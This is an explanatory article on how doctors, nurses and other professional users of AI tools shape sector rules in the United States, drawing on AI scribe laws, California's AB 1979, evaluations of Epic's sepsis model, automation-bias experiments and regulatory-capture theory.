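# How professional users of AI tools shape the AI rules of their sectors

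## Who the professional users are and where AI rules for their work are made

Doctors, nurses, lawyers, teachers, police officers and bank staff increasingly do skilled work with AI tools that other people built. The United States has no single set of rules for those tools. Agencies, legislatures, courts and licensing boards each write rules for the sectors they already oversee, and the professionals who use the tools try to influence those rules through their associations, unions and employers.

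Several institutions can affect how a doctor uses an AI scribe, a program that records the consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could treat the scribe as a medical device. Another part of the federal health department certifies the records software that receives the note. The state legislature can require the doctor to tell the patient about the recording, and the state medical board can discipline the doctor for signing a wrong note. Insurers decide what they will pay for the visit, and a judge may have to decide whether the patient can have a copy of the audio.

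AI scribes are already common. One vendor, Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026). Patients seem largely unaware of AI in their care. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two surveys, in which 81% of physicians told the American Medical Association (AMA) that their practices use AI, while only 16% of patients told the Pew Research Center that a provider had ever used it in their care. The 81% is a little high because it includes 9% who were not sure which uses their practices had adopted.

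### Users, developers, deployers and who speaks for them

A professional user is a person who uses an AI tool in skilled work for a patient, client, pupil or the public, and who did not build it. The developer, or vendor, builds or sells the tool. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, law firm, school district or police force. In a big hospital, these are three parties with different interests. A software company sells an AI scribe, the hospital buys it and decides who uses it, and the doctor signs the notes it drafts. A doctor in solo practice is both user and deployer, so any duty on deployers falls on the same person who has to see the patients.

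Several kinds of organisation claim to speak for people at work, and it is not always clear from their names whom they represent. A professional association represents individual practitioners. The AMA (2024) describes itself as the only national association that brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies. A union, such as the California Nurses Association, bargains with employers on behalf of employees. An employers' association, such as the California Hospital Association, represents the organisations that deploy the tools. A vendors' trade association represents the companies that make them, such as technology firms (TechNet) or device makers (the Advanced Medical Technology Association). America's Physician Groups sounds like a professional association, but its members are medical groups, not individual doctors.

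Nearly all of these groups took a position on one California bill, AB 1979. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps so that licensed staff can still use their own judgement when software informs care, and it bars those organisations from letting AI perform licensed functions independently. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) names the nurses' union as the bill's sponsor and lists the state labour federation and Consumer Watchdog among its supporters. The opponents included the hospital association, Kaiser Permanente, the records-software vendor Epic, TechNet and many chambers of commerce. The dentists' association also opposed the bill outright, while the radiologists' association opposed it unless it was amended. The board warned that positions might have changed after the latest amendments. Many dentists own their practices,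 which may explain why their association sided with the employers.

The California Hospital Association argued in its June letter *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) that AI tools assist clinicians and cut their non-clinical workload. National Nurses United, the California nurses' national union, presented the same bill as a victory over hospital corporations, health plans and the technology industry. Both sides said they wanted clinicians in charge, but they disagreed about whether the law should force employers to keep them there.

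### Where the rules come from

Product regulation applies to the developer, usually before the tool is released. The FDA may regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded administrative support software for health facilities, electronic patient records, and some decision-support software from that definition. Decision-support software must meet certain conditions to be excluded, including that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. There is therefore a good case that a scribe that only writes down what doctor and patient said is exempt from FDA review.

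Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), draws a similar line. It does not consider a scribe that records, transcribes and translates to be a medical device, so long as the scribe adds no clinical content that the health professional did not state. The TGA reviewed 12 widely used scribes and judged that eight had functions likely to make them devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). A TGA review quoted in *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, drew on users' reports that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not identified. In the United States, users can comment on the FDA's draft guidance and requests for information, and clinicians sit on its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which has held two meetings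 on generative AI.

The federal health department, HHS, sets some AI rules through its certification of electronic health-records software. A rule it completed in late 2023 required developers of certified software to disclose 31 facts about each AI tool they supply for clinical decisions. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, this rule covers tools that the FDA does not regulate, because coverage depends on the record system rather than on whether a tool meets the definition of a medical device. Professional users can take part in this rulemaking by submitting written comments.

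Licensing boards license and discipline people, so they have no power over AI vendors. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has 69 member boards. It does no licensing or disciplining itself but writes guidance that the boards may adopt, as its staff lawyer Sherman (2026) explains in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*. In its 2024 guidance, summarised in HealthITAnalytics' *Federation of State Medical Boards publishes AI governance best practices*, the FSMB accepts that boards cannot regulate AI directly and puts responsibility on the physician who chooses to use it. The Oregon Medical Board's *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* (2024) goes further and holds licensees responsible "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice", which covers doctors whose hospital installed the tool without asking them.

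Practising physicians hold most of the seats on state medical boards, which gives the profession a direct role in making licensing rules. The Federation of State Medical Boards also has a new workgroup, which it describes as concentrating on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). Physicians are therefore helping to write policy on software that could do their own work. This is why suspicions of regulatory capture, in which interested parties steer regulation toward their own ends, often start with licensing.

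State supreme courts and bar authorities adopt conduct codes for lawyers, usually modelled on the American Bar Association's. Courts also write procedural rules, including rules on what a lawyer must check or disclose in a filing. In the federal system, committees of judges, practising lawyers and academics draft the national rules and publish them for comment, so lawyers can help write the rules as committee members and comment on the drafts.

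Payment conditions can matter more than prohibitions, because a tool that nobody pays for spreads slowly. When HHS asked in January 2026 how to speed up the use of AI in care, it named regulation, reimbursement and research as its three main levers. Many commenters replied that AI is often valuable for efficiency and prevention, which existing payment models may not reward, according to National Law Review's *HHS Asks the Public* (2026). Doctors have a more direct influence on payment through the AMA, which owns the code set that US physicians use to bill for procedures and whose panel decides which services get a code. Accreditation also affects payment, since hospitals can qualify for Medicare through it. The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, issued its first guidance on responsible AI in September 2025, and Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) reports that a voluntary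 AI certification will follow.

Users have been most visible in state statutes. Senator Pamela Lauria, a practising nurse practitioner, was the Senate sponsor of Rhode Island's AI scribe law of June 2026. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026), she called AI "an incredibly valuable tool" for writing notes and said that patients want to know about it. The House bill as introduced, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), would have required only that providers notify patients. Before it passed, legislators added a duty to review the AI's note for accuracy after the visit. Lauria said that patients can opt out, but the 43-word obligation, reproduced in Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island’s new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026), does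 not give them that right. Louisiana instead requires a spoken disclosure before recording starts, and California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read.

Users can also write bills. In California, an outside organisation can formally sponsor a bill that a legislator carries, and the nurses' union did this twice in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30 and vetoed its companion, AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI recommendation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the Labor Commissioner would have had to decide questions of clinical standards. Newsom also signed a law that bars lawyers from handing core legal work entirely to AI, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*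 (2026). National associations prefer model bills, which are ready-made texts they offer to legislators in every state.

In April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued to block Colorado's broad AI Act, with support from the US Department of Justice. By mid-May the legislature had replaced the act with a much narrower one, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

Liability law settles who pays when a tool causes harm, and judges make much of it case by case. Associations can put their views to judges in amicus briefs, which are written arguments from organisations that are not parties to the case. In Raphael v. Mantei, a patient in Washington State asked for the AI scribe's recording of a telehealth visit in which the physician had ended the doctor-patient relationship. The AMA joined the state's medical and hospital associations in a brief arguing that such audio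 is a temporary aid, like dictation or handwritten notes. *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, an article by Henry that the AMA published, reports that the trial court agreed on August 7, 2026 that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and that state law did not entitle the patient to it. The ruling binds no other court, but it was among the first on the question, and doctors and their employers had argued on the same side.

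### Notice and comment, step by step

Most federal rules on these tools pass through notice and comment, a procedure that Congress laid down in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its legal authority and its reasons. It opens a docket, the public file for that proposal.
2. Anyone may send written comments before a deadline, commonly 30 to 60 days away. A hospital chain, a vendor and a single nurse all file in the same docket.
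3. The agency must consider what it received. Comments are not votes, and a well-evidenced letter can outweigh a thousand identical ones.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation that answers the significant comments. It may keep, change or drop the proposal, but the final text has to be a foreseeable outgrowth of what it first proposed.
5. Anyone the rule injures can sue. A court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection.

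The 2023 disclosure rule for records software shows how slow rulemaking can be. In January 2026 HHS proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the disclosures. The comment period has closed, but as of August the department had not issued a final rule.

Guidance and requests for information resemble this procedure but don't carry its obligations. Guidance, which the FDA uses heavily, is not legally binding, and agencies may usually issue it without a comment period. A request for information, like the HHS one of January 2026, opens a docket without proposing a rule, and the agency doesn't have to respond to the letters it receives. An association's submission to such a request is therefore not, by itself, evidence of influence.

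### Oversight and convenience

Users' requests to regulators can seek oversight or convenience. Oversight means any duty that makes an AI error easier to prevent, detect or trace to someone, such as testing, disclosure, human review, logging, audit or liability. Convenience means a saving of time, money or legal exposure for the user. One way to tell which a letter requests is to suppose the regulator agrees and consider what would then happen to a single wrong output. The request is for oversight if someone would be more likely to catch the error or be held responsible for it, and for convenience if the user would only have less work or less legal exposure.

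Many requests serve both the public interest and the requester's own. A hospital that asks HHS to keep the AI disclosures wants facts that would expose a badly tested tool, but it also wants to save money. According to The Regulatory Review's article, each buyer would have to investigate every algorithm itself without the disclosures.

In its comments on the White House AI Action Plan, the AMA asked for a transparent, coordinated regulatory approach and for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors and performance issues. The limits would clearly be convenient for physicians, but whether they harm oversight depends on where the liability goes. If it moves to the vendor, who can repair the model, someone still answers for the error. If the law caps the physician's share and nobody takes on the rest, the patient bears the remaining cost.

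In the Washington case, keeping the audio from patients spares doctors work and litigation, but the audio is also the best way to check a note that software drafted. The associations answered that only the physician's final note reflects professional judgement. That is a fair description of dictation, but it is less convincing for an AI scribe, which can write down something nobody said.

### The four targets

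Professional users who request a rule also have to choose whom it would bind, and that choice shows who would bear the burden. The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2025) groups new state laws in roughly this way, by what they regulate, with separate headings for insurers' AI, clinical tools and chatbots. Requests from professional users have four targets.

Several responses to the January 2026 request from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the department to support model cards, which describe an AI model's purpose, training data, tested performance and known limits in a standard format. Developers would do most of the work of preparing the cards, and users would get the information.

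Some AI rules govern professional users' own practice, and users bear the burden of these rules themselves. Rhode Island requires clinicians who use an AI scribe to notify patients and check the note, which takes a little time from every one of them, including the senator who sponsored the requirement.

AI used by others also affects professionals' work. For doctors, this mainly means software that health insurers use to decide on claims. A 2025 Texas law, S.B. 815, confirms that the state's insurance commissioner may audit and inspect such tools (AMA, 2025).

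The remaining target is AI offered to the public in place of a professional. The AMA has asked Congress to stop companies from portraying chatbots as licensed clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026). The AMA's *Resolution 1* (2026), submitted in March, would have the association draft model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. Such a rule burdens a competitor, and perhaps patients who cannot get an appointment.

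Professionals who support an AI rule may be seeking to bind their employer or themselves. When a nurses' union sponsors AB 1979, it seeks to bind the hospital that employs its members, while a doctor in solo practice who supported the bill would be accepting a duty on the doctor's own office.

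## The view that professional users make AI rules better

A nurse who asks a legislature to regulate hospital AI has an interest in the outcome, and so does the company that sells the software. The case for giving the nurse's view more weight has four premises. People who use a tool every day see its failures first. They owe duties to patients or clients that a software company does not owe. They are held personally responsible when an AI error does harm. And they know where a rule that reads well will fail in practice. If these premises are true, rules that users help to write should catch more errors, at lower cost, than rules that officials and vendors write alone.

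### Duty, accountability and practical knowledge

The premises about duty and accountability are the easier ones to defend. A doctor has to put the patient's interest first, and a lawyer the client's. The vendor's contract is usually with the hospital or law firm, not with the patient or client. Doctors also answer to licensing boards, while vendors do not. In Oregon, doctors must answer even for a tool that the hospital chose, which gives them good reason to ask how well it works.

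Accountability gives professional users a reason to care about AI errors, but it does not settle which kind of rule they will ask for. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, takes both facts from a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who writes on professional ethics. Sánchez also describes how a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. A clinician in this position would like a more accurate tool, but would also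 welcome a rule that moved the liability to someone else.

Practical knowledge matters most when a duty takes time to carry out. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* gives an example from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps. Endoscopists should report the polyps that the software misses, because safety monitoring depends on these reports, but the reporting must not add much to their workload. A regulator with no experience of endoscopy could easily write a reporting duty that endoscopists don't have time to carry out.

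### Epic's sepsis alert

The best evidence that users see failures first comes from a hospital warning system. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the records-software vendor Epic released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic had developed it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

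In 2021, clinicians and researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital ran the model, published an evaluation of it. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019 and identified the patients with sepsis using a definition close to Medicare's. They excluded scores that the model produced after a clinician had intervened, because a warning is no use by then.

The alert caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The researchers also measured discrimination, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

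An alert helps most when clinicians have not yet acted. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7%) had both an alert and late antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, a physician on the team, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh concluded that clinical software needs more regulatory oversight and that hospitals need open-source models they can test and switch off.

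According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients, had defined sepsis differently from Epic and had ignored two published studies of its performance. Singh agreed that the definitions differed and did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The point about calibration is weaker, because rescaling a score does not change how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without it, although retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have improved this.

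The company then changed the product in the directions critics had suggested. The second version, released in 2022, used a different type of algorithm and let hospitals tune the model to their own historical data. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on internal documents, that Epic recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and moved toward a more commonly accepted definition of sepsis onset.

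Outside researchers kept testing both versions. The first did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In a further evaluation of that version on 77,000 adults (University of Michigan, 2024), the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, 62% of the time before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% of the time before anyone had ordered a blood culture (Becker's Hospital Review, *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). The researchers suspected that the model was relying on signs in the record that doctors already thought the patient might have sepsis.

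*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Singh and another member of the 2021 team also worked on this study. Discrimination improved from 0.65–0.84 with the old model to 0.82–0.92 with the new one in the same patients, but false alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

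Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the model's measured discrimination depended heavily on which scores they counted. It was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began and 0.62 when they used every score.

Wong and colleagues also give a good example of practical knowledge. The new model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count result is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and run one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that gap. A rule that relied on the software to screen every patient on arrival would have missed them, and the people who draw the blood are the most likely to point this out.

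By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan evaluation, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Criticism from users had led the vendor to change its product, but no rule required customers to switch.

Users found the fault before any regulator acted, but individual clinicians had not found it at the bedside. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the alert was less effective than Michigan's doctors had thought. They did notice the false alarms, which are obvious once a patient turns out not to have sepsis. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* describes alerts so frequent that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

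Missed cases are much harder to notice. A nurse who treats a septic patient without an alert sees only a sick patient. Only someone with the records of thousands of patients could learn that the tool had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. The first premise is therefore true of a hospital with analysts and access to its own data, but much less true of the people a professional association usually represents.

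### Clinicians and wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have overruled it, give reason to doubt that users are good judges of even the errors that appear in front of them.

Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez reviews, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Expertise helped a good deal, but very experienced readers still misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

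Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

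Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured clinicians' trust in AI advice separately from whether they followed it. They showed 68 clinicians, 59 of them registered nurses, 21 short cases with an AI recommendation, which was deliberately wrong in 11 cases. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but still accepted half of them. They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations. The exact rate means little, because participants came from a paid online panel and reported their own credentials, and most nurses do not usually diagnose patients. The gap between doubting a recommendation and rejecting it is more interesting, because a survey of clinicians' trust would miss it.

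The same tools can also improve clinicians' diagnoses. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 simulated consultations on difficult cases, some with a diagnostic assistant and some without any outside aid. The doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave that diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not. The second difference could be due to chance, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Still, a tool can help on average and mislead in particular cases, and the doctors, who rated the assistant highly, would have noticed the help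 more easily.

Software can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they worked with an AI that had missed those cancers.

All of these experiments used simulated cases or test sets, with far more errors than a deployed tool would normally make, and no patient was at risk. Newer models than ChatGPT-4o will make fewer errors, but that does not show how people will respond to the errors that remain. The weakness is also not specific to AI advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians did about as badly with the same wrong advice whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which pools the research on this question, supports the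 moderate conclusion that wrong advice often lowers accuracy, but that experts and more self-confident users follow it less.

### Skill after routine use

Users might also lose skill without knowing it, and then misjudge how well they could manage if the tool failed. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI polyp detection. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

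That is a large fall for a cancer-prevention procedure, but no endoscopist could have noticed it. Each performed about 34 unassisted colonoscopies on average in the second period, so the drop amounts to roughly two fewer patients with a detected adenoma per doctor.

The study was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could also explain the result. A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. They measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced endoscopists the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, so the software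 neither helped them nor left them worse off. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After its removal their rate was 36.3%, which was no different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics.

The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors through every phase, which makes it the better test of whether doctors keep their skills once AI is removed. But it was small, and three of the less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Its margin of error does not rule out a modest loss of skill. Loss of skill is possible but far from established, and a rule requiring regular unassisted practice would be hard to justify on this evidence alone.

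### How programmers judged their own speed

Users also tell regulators how much time their tools save. The most careful comparison of how much time users think they save with how much they actually save comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It studied programmers, who need no licence and have no patients, but who use AI heavily and whose work is easy to time.

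Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate than the programmers', with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

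In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which no longer found a slowdown. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that recent models materially speed developers up.

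The gap between what users believe and what studies measure is still a reason for caution, even though the slowdown no longer is. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because people do more low-value tasks once those become quick. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could check the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

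A doctor who says that an AI scribe saves an hour a day may be right, but an agency that receives such a figure should ask whether anyone timed the work.

### Knowing the work and knowing the model

The main objection to the argument from expertise is that a person can know a job thoroughly but know little about the model that supports it. Sánchez makes nearly this point about the sepsis alert. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge calibration, which is whether, for example, a fifth of the patients with a 20% risk score develop sepsis.

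The same review includes a clearer example, a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it selected too few Black patients. In the researchers' simulation, using a direct measure of illness instead raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse could have known every patient on the list well and still missed the fault, because it came from the developer's much earlier choice to use spending as the measure.

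The reply goes too far if it limits users to questions of workflow, because practitioners are also well qualified to say what a model should predict. The Michigan critique depended on people who knew hospitals well enough to object that billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis, and that clinicians sometimes miss it. Checking whether a model predicts what it should takes pooled records and statistical skill, which some hospitals have but most individual practitioners do not.

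Users' testimony is often the best evidence a regulator can get for rules about the work itself, such as who receives an alert, how long staff may silence it, when a clinician can realistically tell a patient about a recording, and how an error report reaches someone who will read it. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the number of alerts substantially without making the remaining ones more accurate. Someone who works on the ward has to say whether that trade-off is acceptable.

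Rules about the model itself cover how much testing a vendor must do, which patients it must test on, how it must report the results and when it must test again. Hospitals and researchers who can show measurements are the more useful commenters on these rules. The 31 disclosures that HHS now proposes to drop are rules of this kind, since The Regulatory Review's article argues that they were meant more for purchasing officers and quality committees than for bedside clinicians. If a clinician never reads them, that is therefore weak evidence that they are useless.

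Rules that rely on a human check are the hardest case, because they depend on how the person and the model perform together. California's AB 1979 protects clinicians' freedom to disagree with the software, but the experiments on wrong advice suggest that this freedom will not be enough. Clinicians cannot easily estimate how many errors they let through, because they don't notice those errors. Sánchez proposes that health systems try out two safety indicators: how often clinicians override the AI and how well they perform without it. A legislature could add a third by requiring hospitals to occasionally plant known errors and count how many their staff catch.

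## The view that professional users put convenience first

On a sceptical view of professional lobbying, users will press for rules that save them time and resist duties to check, log and disclose, because other people bear most of the risk when nobody checks. For example, planting errors in AI output and counting how many the staff catch would take up nurses' and doctors' time, while most of the benefit would go to patients. Sceptics think this mismatch between who does the work and who benefits matters more than anything users know about their tools.

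### Concentrated benefits and scattered risks

The theory behind this view goes back at least to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. He applied the argument to occupations too. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase.

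Stigler's explanation was that voters have to spend time learning about a policy, and few will do that to avoid a small loss. When a policy gives a few people a large benefit and everyone else a small loss, the few campaign for it and the rest hardly notice. Organised customers can change this. Veterinarians were the only occupation in Stigler's sample with a well-defined set of customers (livestock farmers), and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. Stigler admitted that his statistical results on licensing were not robust, and a fiftieth-anniversary critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

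Patients are harder to organise than livestock farmers. An AI scribe can save a doctor time at every visit, while each patient faces only a small risk from an error in the notes and may not know that software drafted them. Few people submit comments to a federal docket about a risk like that.

In a 1980 book, reviewed in DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who benefits and who bears the burden. He called it client politics when a small group benefits and the public bears the burden. Excusing doctors from checking AI notes would be an example. A rule that makes them check puts the burden on a small group and spreads the benefits widely. Wilson called this pattern entrepreneurial politics, since it usually takes a determined politician or campaigner to win such a rule. Senator Lauria played this part in Rhode Island, although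 the duty to check notes also applies to her.

Wilson thought simple capture theory was much too crude, and he gave weight to ideas and professional norms as well as material interests. DeLong also repeats a question from another reviewer, Schuck, about the common situation in which nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. Many AI rules are like this, and doctors, for example, can't campaign for the rule that suits them best if they don't yet know which one it is.

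Doctors also have trouble organising, because there are many of them and each would benefit from a favourable rule whether or not they had paid for the lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups overcome this problem only when an organisation can force people to pay dues or offers its members something besides lobbying. Unions relied on compulsory membership. The AMA used subtler pressure, but Olson thought that doctors joined mostly for benefits such as its journals and help in defending malpractice suits, and that its political power was a by-product. Consumers had no equivalent organisation. *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005) reports that Olson's argument has found poor empirical support in business lobbying, where it should work best, so it is better treated as a reason for suspicion than as a prediction.

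### A worked example: checking an AI-written note

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a doctor needs 2 minutes to check an AI-written note and that the doctor's time is worth $3 a minute, so checking costs $6 a note. Suppose also that one note in 5,000 contains a serious error that will cause $50,000 of harm if nobody corrects it, which averages $10 of harm a note. If checking catches every error, a rule that makes doctors check gives society a net gain of $4 a note.

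The doctor bears only part of the loss, because the patient bears some of the harm and insurance usually pays most of any malpractice claim. A doctor who bears 20% of the loss spends $6 on checking to save $2, ending up $4 worse off. That doctor has a financial reason to oppose the rule even though society would gain from it.

The doctor breaks even at a share of 60% and gains $2 a note at 80%. But a doctor who gains from checking would do it without a rule, so in this simple model the rule changes behaviour only among doctors who would rather not have it.

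Checking rarely catches every error. If it catches a fraction *c* of them, society saves 10*c* dollars a note, so the rule is worth its cost only when *c* is above 60%. A doctor who bears a share *s* of the loss saves 10*sc* dollars a note. The table shows the doctor's net gain or loss per note. In the bottom row the doctor bears the whole loss, so the figures there are also society's net gain or loss.

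| Share of the loss the doctor bears | Checking catches all errors | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$4.00 | −$4.40 | −$5.00 |
| 60% | $0.00 | −$1.20 | −$3.00 |
| 80% | +$2.00 | +$0.40 | −$2.00 |
| 100% | +$4.00 | +$2.00 | −$1.00 |

If checking catches 80% of errors, society still gains $2 a note, but a doctor gains only by bearing more than 75% of the loss from errors. If it catches only half, the rule costs society $1 a note, and a doctor who opposes it purely out of self-interest happens to be right. A regulator who hears only that doctors oppose a checking rule can't tell which case applies.

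### How realistic the example is

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a trial in which 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe in the summer of 2024. The physicians rated 356 draft notes and judged that 19 of them (5.3%) contained an error that would pose a serious risk if left uncorrected. That is far more than the example's one in 5,000, but most risky errors never do $50,000 of damage. The example's rate would be right if about one in 270 of these errors did. Nobody knows the real proportion, and scribes have changed since 2024.

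In the vendor's data, physicians also left 15% of 960 drafts unedited. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because about two-thirds of the rated drafts had nothing wrong with them.

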